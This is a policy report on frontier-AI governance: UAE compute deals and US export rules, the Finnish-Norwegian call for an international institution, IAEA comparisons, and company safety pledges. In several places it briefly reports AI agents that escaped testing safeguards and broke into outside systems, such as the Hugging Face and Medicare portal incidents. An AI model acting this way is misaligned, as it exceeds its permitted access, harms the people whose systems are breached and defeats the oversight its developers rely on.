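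A government that can provide computing could gain influence over standards, because a developer short of computing has good reason to listen to it. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and a new AI campus can wait years. In the Emirates, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Because this can save a developer years of waiting, the government could ask for safeguards in return.

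An investor could do the same. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks with several Emirati funds, including Abu Dhabi's MGX, about anchoring a US$30 billion funding round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that the round could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, an investor that supplied the whole $30 billion would get only about 2 percent of the company, too little to direct it. A fund's best chance to ask for a safeguard would therefore come before it invested. Neither article mentions such a request.

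### Capacity planned and capacity built

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, planned for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that Abu Dhabi's G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025) that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

By August 2026 G42's data-centre business, Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside them, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described these 200 megawatts as almost finished. The National reported on 27 October that they were still expected to come online by the end of the year. They made up 4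 percent of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, and everything beyond the 1-gigawatt phase was still only a plan.

The rest will need a lot of new electricity. At full load, Stargate's 1 gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, and the whole campus would raise national consumption by about a quarter. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant for data centres. In January the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the campus would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than the spring 2025 estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

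War has added to the cost and the risk. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters reported in September that the government was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. Splitting it up could make it less useful for training large models, because training works best when the chips are close together.

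### The agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI and G42 have been partners since 2023. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency WAM that early talks with officials were about chip and energy supply and which countries could put AI to use (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). Stargate UAE followed as the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build AI capacity in coordination with the US government. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

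On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi bodies signed four more agreements with OpenAI, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- The Abu Dhabi government will convert some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
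- Mubadala, a state investor, will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread advanced AI in government, business and education.

Infobae notes that the official text gives no contract sums. Abu Dhabi presents the second agreement as a step towards the world's first "AI-native government", but The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* points out that so far it consists of a single pilot on food imports.

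That pilot contains the clearest conditions the host has placed on the developer. The system must link each assessment to the regulation behind it, officials make the final decisions, and the computing takes place inside the Emirates. These are sensible safeguards that other governments could copy, but they control how Abu Dhabi uses a finished model, not how OpenAI trains its models, what it tests before release or whom it notifies when an agent enters someone else's system. The contracts may go further than the announcements, but outsiders cannot check.

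### What Washington requires

The United States places much stricter conditions on the Emirates, because the campus runs on American chips and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. G42's partnership with OpenAI drew the attention of American officials who were trying to keep such hardware from China, according to The Cairo Review's *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow*.

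The main terms are in a US Commerce Department rule of 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule gave the country easier access to many sensitive goods but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, except for approved recipients. These are Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, with their subsidiaries.

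G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" by then or the department renews it. The rule does not define "U.S. companies", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export specialists had never seen such a clause. The clause might only require G42 to register in an American state, or it might require the sale of a majority stake, which G42 has reportedly explored. The approvals for the American companies have no expiry date, so OpenAI could end up with more secure access to chips in Abu Dhabi than the Emirati company building its data centre.

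Access also depends on investment. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* explains that the Emirates had to reaffirm a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Some Emirati companies have set up compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cyber security and the diversion of chips to other users.

The US government has some control over whom Emirati data centres may serve, because the rule that has restricted chip exports to Singapore since 19 November also covers how chips are used after they arrive. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The restriction can apply to chips already in place if a data centre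 later takes on such a customer, and exporters must obtain evidence that the data centre checks who owns its customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

None of these conditions concerns what an AI model can do. They could stop a Chinese company from renting the chips, but an approved American company could use the same chips to run an agent that had not passed any outside safety test.

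### What Emirati developers have promised

Emirati developers also train their own models, such as Core42's Jais. In 2024 G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre that develops the Falcon models, signed the Seoul commitments. Signatories agreed to publish their plans for managing severe risks. G42 published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, which sets capability thresholds for help with biological threats and for offensive hacking. If a model reaches a threshold, G42 is to strengthen the safeguards on the model's release and its protection against theft.

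G42's policy resembles those of the large American developers and shares their main weakness, which is that the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. The policy also applies only to G42's models. OpenAI's policy governs the models OpenAI releases, even when they run in a building G42 owns.

The government has supported several international statements on AI safety. In November 2026 it signed the Children First Declaration, which aims to protect minors from untested AI models, as The National reports. It also signed the call for safeguards that Norway and Finland launched in September, and it belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members promote safe and trustworthy AI.

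### The San Francisco Declaration

Reports differ on how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counted nine. The US State Department's list, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), has ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The department dates the signing to 15 November, a day earlier than The National does. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, so the list may have grown since.

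The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect the infrastructure behind AI, such as ports, communications networks, energy supplies and digital platforms. The text uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. It sets no penalties, but the signatories resolved to create working groups. The five proposed groups include one on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

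The Declaration mainly aims to protect AI from theft and sabotage. This partly overlaps with the aim of a frontier safety standard, which is to protect people from AI, because a stolen model can be dangerous and the Declaration also mentions the misuse of technology. But it contains no duty to test a model, no capability threshold and no rule on reporting incidents. Iran has threatened the UAE's data centres, so the government had good reason to sign the Declaration whatever its views on regulating developers.

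The Declaration comes from Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The Emirates attended the group's first summit in December 2025 but did not sign its founding declaration then, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. The country was a member by June 2026. Bean, who defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases China's foreign ministry as responding to the Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The working groups could give the Emirates a chance to help write common rules, but judging by the proposed subjects, these would mostly concern trade and security.

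### Leverage or dependence

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in AI on its own, but that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice by acting together. The Gulf states would be natural partners, and their oil producers have coordinated before. But *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* observes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building competing infrastructure instead of pooling computing or buying it jointly, which weakens both in negotiations with technology companies.

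Some analysts think the Gulf states already have considerable leverage. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, sees their dealings with American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers as a way to gain more freedom of action. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* adds that they could pursue their ambitions without the United States, though the route would be longer and involve China.

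This leverage depends on a believable threat to go elsewhere. In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told an American audience, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was "all in on American tech". He may have been exaggerating for his hosts, but changing suppliers would be expensive for a campus designed around American chips.

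The Emirates has still gained a good deal. Its government and leading AI company can receive chips without a licence, while exports to Singapore have become harder. Hosting data centres only partly explains these gains. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing Emirati help in the conflict with Iran and investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion, contributions that few small states could match.

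The case for dependence seems stronger at present. Chips become outdated within a few years, so the campus will keep needing American approval for new ones. The Middle East Institute expects data centres in the Gulf to "anchor American standards" in the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. If that happens, the UAE will help spread rules it had little part in writing. The April 2027 deadline should show how much bargaining power the country has. It will have resisted an explicit American demand if G42 keeps both its chips and its Emirati ownership, but the argument for leverage will look much weaker if G42 has to sell a controlling stake to keep the chips.

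Even if the Emirates won that dispute, the result would concern supply rather than safety rules. Nothing in the American chip rules, the announced agreements with OpenAI or the San Francisco Declaration shows that the Emirates changed the wording of a frontier safety rule. It could try to set one for companies that use its data centres. G42 could require any company that tests agents there to isolate them from outside systems and report an escape within a day. A developer could avoid the rule by testing elsewhere, but after the attack on Hugging Face it would struggle to justify its objection.

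## The Finnish and Norwegian call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations in New York. Their boldest proposal was an international institution for frontier AI, although neither country has a frontier developer for it to oversee. The Emirati foreign minister signed the call that day, joining other leaders in asking for frontier AI rules much stricter than any his own country has.

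Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that concerns from people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, Anews reported. The text also mentions AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered other people's systems. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best option (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

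### What the signatories ask for

The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under 300 words long and contains three requests:

1. Companies should "develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
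2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

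The word "mandatory" is oddly placed. A company cannot really make a test mandatory for itself, because it can change its policy later. Only a government can do that, but the second request, which is addressed to governments, is for common standards and does not include legislation. The signatories may well have had laws in mind, but a government can sign the text as written without promising to pass any. This suits a country such as Singapore, which prefers voluntary rules at home.

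Testing before release would also have done little about the break-ins that alarmed the signatories, and shared incident reports would have helped more. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the call three days before he disclosed the breach of the Medicare portal, according to the dates in UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

Small countries would probably benefit most from the least noticed part of the call, which covers access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Norway has no seat in the network of government testing institutes, and most African and Asian countries have no such institute. But the call includes no funding, so someone would still have to pay for the access.

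### Counting the signatures

On 21 September, the Finnish president's page listed 22 signatories. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps by counting Finland's two leaders separately. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

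The original list included Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Finland, Ireland and Estonia. It also included larger countries such as Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and Türkiye, which rarely appear together in AI policy. This range is the call's main achievement so far because it shows that demand for outside testing extends beyond Europe and beyond democracies.

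The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The American and Chinese absences matter most, since almost all the developers the institution would examine are in those two countries. Britain's absence is more puzzling, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN General Assembly that his country would lead work on a global AI agreement. Britain will also chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham may have preferred to start with his own text.

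### How far the atomic agency is a model

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA performs versions of all three functions in the call, but it has advantages that an AI institution would lack.

Setting standards is the easiest IAEA function to copy. The agency publishes safety standards for reactors, radioactive waste and much else. These generally do not bind a country unless it accepts the agency's help with a project or writes them into its own law, as many countries do. An AI institution could work the same way, but like the standards committees, it would have to start with standards for incident reports and test records and leave tests for loss of control until later.

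Press reports made the proposed standards sound firmer than they are. The Swiss financial site cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The published text does not say the standards would be binding, and its phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only recommending a method for others to use.

The comparison helps least with verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a country without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. They can do this because uranium and plutonium are scarce physical substances. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so it knows how small a loss it has to detect.

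A model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors can't weigh its dangerous abilities, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about them. Inspectors could more easily count the advanced chips in a data centre and check its electricity use. Hosts such as the Emirates could therefore offer something valuable by opening their data centres to inspection. But a chip count would show only how much computing power a developer had, not whether the developer used it to train a dangerous model or to answer millions of harmless questions.

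The two systems would also inspect different countries. Nuclear inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open. The states without weapons accepted inspections partly because their neighbours would face them too, and partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI institution would instead have to inspect the countries that lead in AI, and it is hard to see what Norway or Kenya could offer the United States in return for inspecting OpenAI.

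The IAEA convenes states through its Board of Governors, which has 35 members and meets several times a year. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The board cannot punish a country itself, and any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a punishment.

Before an AI institution could convene the states, it would need thresholds and a way to detect when a model had crossed one. The signatories refer to capability, not computing power, so someone would have to test for it. The developer would usually learn the result first, and unless a law required it to report a crossing, the states would meet only if it chose to tell them.

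It is also unclear what the states would do once they met. They might ask a developer to delay a release, help hospitals and power companies prepare for new kinds of attack, or only exchange information. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen print a news agency summary in which the institution summons states that cross the agreed limits. The call itself does not say this, and it would make little sense, since a company is much more likely than a state to cross one.

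Hindustan Times points out that the call creates no UN agency, thresholds or worldwide testing requirement. The signatories also did not specify how members would vote, which matters a great deal to small states. Every country has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference, but the board reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats for the United States and China and leave Finland to compete for one of the rest.

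These gaps are defensible because 20 governments had to accept the text. Fewer would have signed if it had set a specific threshold, and fewer still if it had included a voting rule. But the hardest negotiations have not begun, and the signatories have agreed only that UN members should "explore" the idea.

### What the UN already has

The "existing international mechanisms" in the text presumably include two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has 40 members. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Inegbedion in *The fever in Geneva*. The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, so a Finnish member would not speak for Finland. Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa,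 a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel assesses research and reports its findings but does not recommend policies to governments. In its preliminary report, published about a week before the UN's July meeting on AI, the panel warned that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. On the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch, it released a brief on the risk of people losing control of AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed both and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel needs their help because it cannot compel companies to share test results.

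The panel could still advise on where to put a capability threshold. Deciding that a particular model had crossed the threshold would be riskier for the panel, because the decision could cost a company billions and start a dispute between governments. Some of those governments would then have a reason to fight over who sits on the panel. Another body should probably make that decision, using the panel's evidence.

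The second UN body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with companies, academics and civil society groups also taking part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Participants do not vote on rules. The chairs write a summary of the discussion, but it does not bind governments.

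The Dialogue is in theory fairer to small countries than any other arrangement for AI, since Estonia has the same right to attend as China, but that right is worth little because the meeting decides nothing. At another UN event in Geneva that week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that getting 193 member states to agree was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

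Companies are more prominent in a third body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch in July. Its 40 or more members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. It deals mainly with access to technology and has no regulatory role. Academics and campaigners complained in an open letter that it left them out. If governments built a safety institution on this model, the companies it oversaw would help run it without their critics.

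None of these bodies could easily take on verification. The General Assembly can create a panel or a meeting by resolution, but a resolution cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors. That would take a treaty, and each country would decide whether to join.

### China's organisation and America's objection

China is setting up its own institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. President Xi Jinping said the organisation responds to the wishes of the Global South, the mostly poorer countries outside the Western alliances.

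The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization aims to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe, and equitable", according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The announcement does not mention testing models or reporting incidents. The organisation might take up such work later, but so far it seems more concerned with sharing the benefits of AI, a sensible priority for many poorer countries, than with restraining the companies that build it.

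A country can support both initiatives. Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Guterres has spoken warmly of both. The Shanghai organisation already has a founding agreement and a headquarters, while the institution Norway and Finland want is still an idea. The danger for them is that countries with only a handful of AI officials may decide that one new institution is enough.

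The United States has objected to the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to impose centralised control on AI. He spoke before the break-ins of 2026, but the US government has acted consistently with that position since. It has preferred agreements with its own companies and selected partners, where it can choose the terms.

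One of those partners is now China. After a summit in late September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

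Bessent's plans overlap with the Finnish and Norwegian proposal. They include a discussion of how to test models and a way to bring governments together in an emergency, but nothing like verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

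Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, small states should not expect the Dialogue to grow into a wider system. It could still make everyone safer by preventing the two powers from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Small states are not part of these talks. Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into systems in China or the United States could be a reason for a warning. The breach of Australia's health portal by an American company's agent would not have counted, because the victim was in neither country. Any threshold the two governments choose could also become the world's working standard, since their companies build nearly all the models it would apply to. Other countries would then adopt a definition of "serious" that excluded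 harm to them.

### Making market access conditional

The signatories do control access to their own markets. In an October commentary for Project Syndicate that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers combine their markets and admit only developers that meet common safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and run a common system for monitoring incidents.

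If fifteen countries adopted the plan, a developer would have its new model tested once, by an approved evaluator in one of them, and the other fourteen would accept the result. A country that could not afford a testing institute would get the same protection as one that could. The group could also require developers to report incidents worldwide as a condition of sale, including accidents during internal tests in California.

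The European Union can already keep a model off its market, and eight of the call's original 20 countries are EU members, so the plan would add most by bringing in large markets outside Europe. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Of these, only South Africa was on the call's list of 21 September. Their coalition would therefore need several governments that had not signed even a non-binding text.

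A call from several countries is harder to refuse than a call from one. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, one policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another speaker had found that some people at American frontier companies wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. The meeting's rules kept both speakers anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely insiders share this view.

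The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* similarly argues that a company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss a whole bloc's. That is probably true of companies, but the US government may be harder to manage. In November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American firms that build data centres abroad. His government also already decides who may buy advanced chips, and it might delay shipments to a country that blocked an American model.

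A coalition also gives each member a reason to cheat. If fourteen countries enforce the condition, the fifteenth can waive it to attract AI offices and get new models to its businesses first. Open-weight models are another gap, because border controls cannot stop a download. The group could still bar its banks and government agencies, which are among the customers developers most want, from using an untested model.

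Brookings argues that joint action by middle powers should remain modest. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates in these countries to focus on national interests instead of global governance. His advice could still fit the plan, since a government may impose a test purely to protect its own hospitals. But if each member of a coalition imposed tests for its own reasons, the coalition would need a way to keep them compatible.

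### Australia goes first

Australia has gone further than any other signatory towards setting such a condition, with the mandatory rules it announced on 10 November. The government intends to legislate in 2027, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*.

The foreign minister, Penny Wong, presented the plan as foreign policy in a speech on 24 November. She said that Australia had helped shape international rules on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and that with AI "we intend to do it again". She also said the country could not wait for international treaties, according to El Balad. This is compatible with signing the call, because national laws could give a later treaty something to build on, but it suggests that one of the best-placed signatories does not expect the institution soon.

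Lowy compares the plan with Australia's treatment of social media companies. Since December 2025 the largest platforms have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, and they have stayed in the country. This is encouraging, but the comparison makes the AI plan look slightly more promising than it is. A developer has more to lose from letting outsiders examine an unreleased model than a platform does from removing some young users, and Australia is a small market of about 27 million people. If OpenAI and its rivals accept independent evaluation there, other governments will find it much easier to ask for the same. If one of them withdraws a product instead, the case for governments acting together will look stronger.

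### The case for enforcing existing law first

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, immediately objected to the call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency that society was losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable for harm. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

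History partly supports him on speed. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's founding statute took effect in July 1957. Governments then took more than a decade to agree on the treaty that made inspections a general duty. AI developers release several generations of models in less time than the agency took to open. But governments can act quickly after a shock. They adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A similar agreement for AI incidents could come long before an institution with inspectors.

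Existing law is also less ready than Spielkamp suggests. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, which would exceed €1 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion, but nobody has yet established that the Act covers a developer's internal tests. Laws against computer attacks generally require proof that a person meant to break in, which is hard to show when an agent breaks in on its own initiative. Australia's review of the Medicare breach recommended revising the criminal law, which suggests that prosecutors there lacked suitable laws.

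Spielkamp's main point still holds despite these difficulties. The Commission has barely used its existing powers, and a government that asks for a new institution while leaving those powers unused gives people reason to doubt that it would use the institution. Enforcement would also help the signatories' cause, because a court ruling on the Hugging Face break-in would show which gaps a treaty had to fill. However, his approach mainly protects people in Europe and the United States. Kenya and Moldova cannot impose fines large enough to matter to OpenAI, and they have more to gain from a common system.

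### Before the Geneva summit

The next major opportunity to advance these proposals is an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a coordinated safety agenda and clear limits that frontier developers must not cross. Switzerland, the host, was not an original signatory. One of its ministers, Albert Rösti, has asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Wide participation will help poorer countries and campaigners to be heard, but drafting a threshold with hundreds of participants is difficult, so the signatories would need to draft it before the summit.

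Norway will make frontier AI safety its first priority when it chairs cooperation on digital policy among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister for digitalisation, announced this in Copenhagen on 6 November, and his ministry says Norway will follow up the call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). When a journalist asked him in September what a call like this changes, Micaelsen did not claim much for it, saying that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had because a few companies in a few countries lead the research.

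The region is a good place to begin, because six of its eight countries were on the original list. Sweden and Lithuania were not, so persuading them would be an early test of Norway's chairmanship. At the same meeting, the ministers said their countries relied too heavily on a few digital suppliers and discussed closer cooperation on procuring cloud connectivity. The eight governments could also agree to buy AI services only from developers that admit independent evaluators. That would make the call's first request a condition of their contracts, without a treaty or a new law.

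Finland, unlike Norway, is an EU member with a vote on the AI Board, so it can press the Commission to use its powers over developers. That would also address part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Together, the two countries could bring a short draft to Geneva that defines one capability threshold and sets out who must report a crossing, to whom and how quickly. Some of the call's supporters would probably reject the draft, but the remaining governments would have agreed on a rule specific enough to show whether a developer had broken it.

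## Safety pledges signed by companies and governments together

No company signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, although the leaders addressed their first request to companies. At other meetings, governments have persuaded developers to sign pledges alongside them, in the same document or a parallel one. Such pledges are quick to arrange because no legislature has to vote on them. They are worth arranging if companies promise more, or keep their promises better, when governments also sign.

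### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places, according to NCC Group's *News reaction* (2024). More joined later, and officials last added names on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but only companies made the promises, so AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reasonably classes it as a private-sector text.

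The companies promised to manage the risks of their frontier models, to make people inside the company accountable for doing so and to be open with the public about both. Each company mainly had to produce a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would explain in the framework which risks it considered severe, at what threshold they became intolerable and what it would do if it could not stay below that threshold, which could include not releasing the model.

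Governments signed separate texts. The leaders of ten countries, including Singapore and the United States, joined the European Union in a general declaration on cooperation, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers were more specific. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without suitable safeguards. Companies and governments were therefore both working on thresholds at the same time. More than two years later, Finland and Norway asked for an institution to act when a model crossed a threshold but did not name a threshold, which suggests that governments had made little progress on them.

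Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, though not necessarily twelve of the original sixteen signatories, because other companies joined the commitments later. Publishing a policy is the easiest part of the promise to keep. Each company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, so it can claim to have respected its thresholds without any outsider having seen the test results. After the break-ins of 2026, outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had broken its own policy, because each company was also the main judge of that.

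An earlier pledge is a better test of compliance because it named a specific action. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, almost six months later, three of them had not given the British testing institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The government had signed up to the plan and had testers ready. Britain has since made arrangements to test unreleased models, so the pledge had some effect, though late. Journalists could report the delay because the institute knew which models it had not received, whereas nobody outside the companies knows as much about most of the Seoul promises.

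### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron held a video call with about 50 political leaders, researchers and heads of AI companies, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Unlike at Seoul, governments and companies signed the same document, which France and Canada call the Paris Call and the Netherlands calls the Paris Declaration. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments and the September call as groundwork. The document isn't legally binding, and the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes.

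The full text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains promises of very different strength:

| Promise | Who makes it | Wording that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers, developers | No deadline |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
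| Comply strictly with safety standards, with independent evaluation | All signatories | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Make clear in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | They "recognize the need" |
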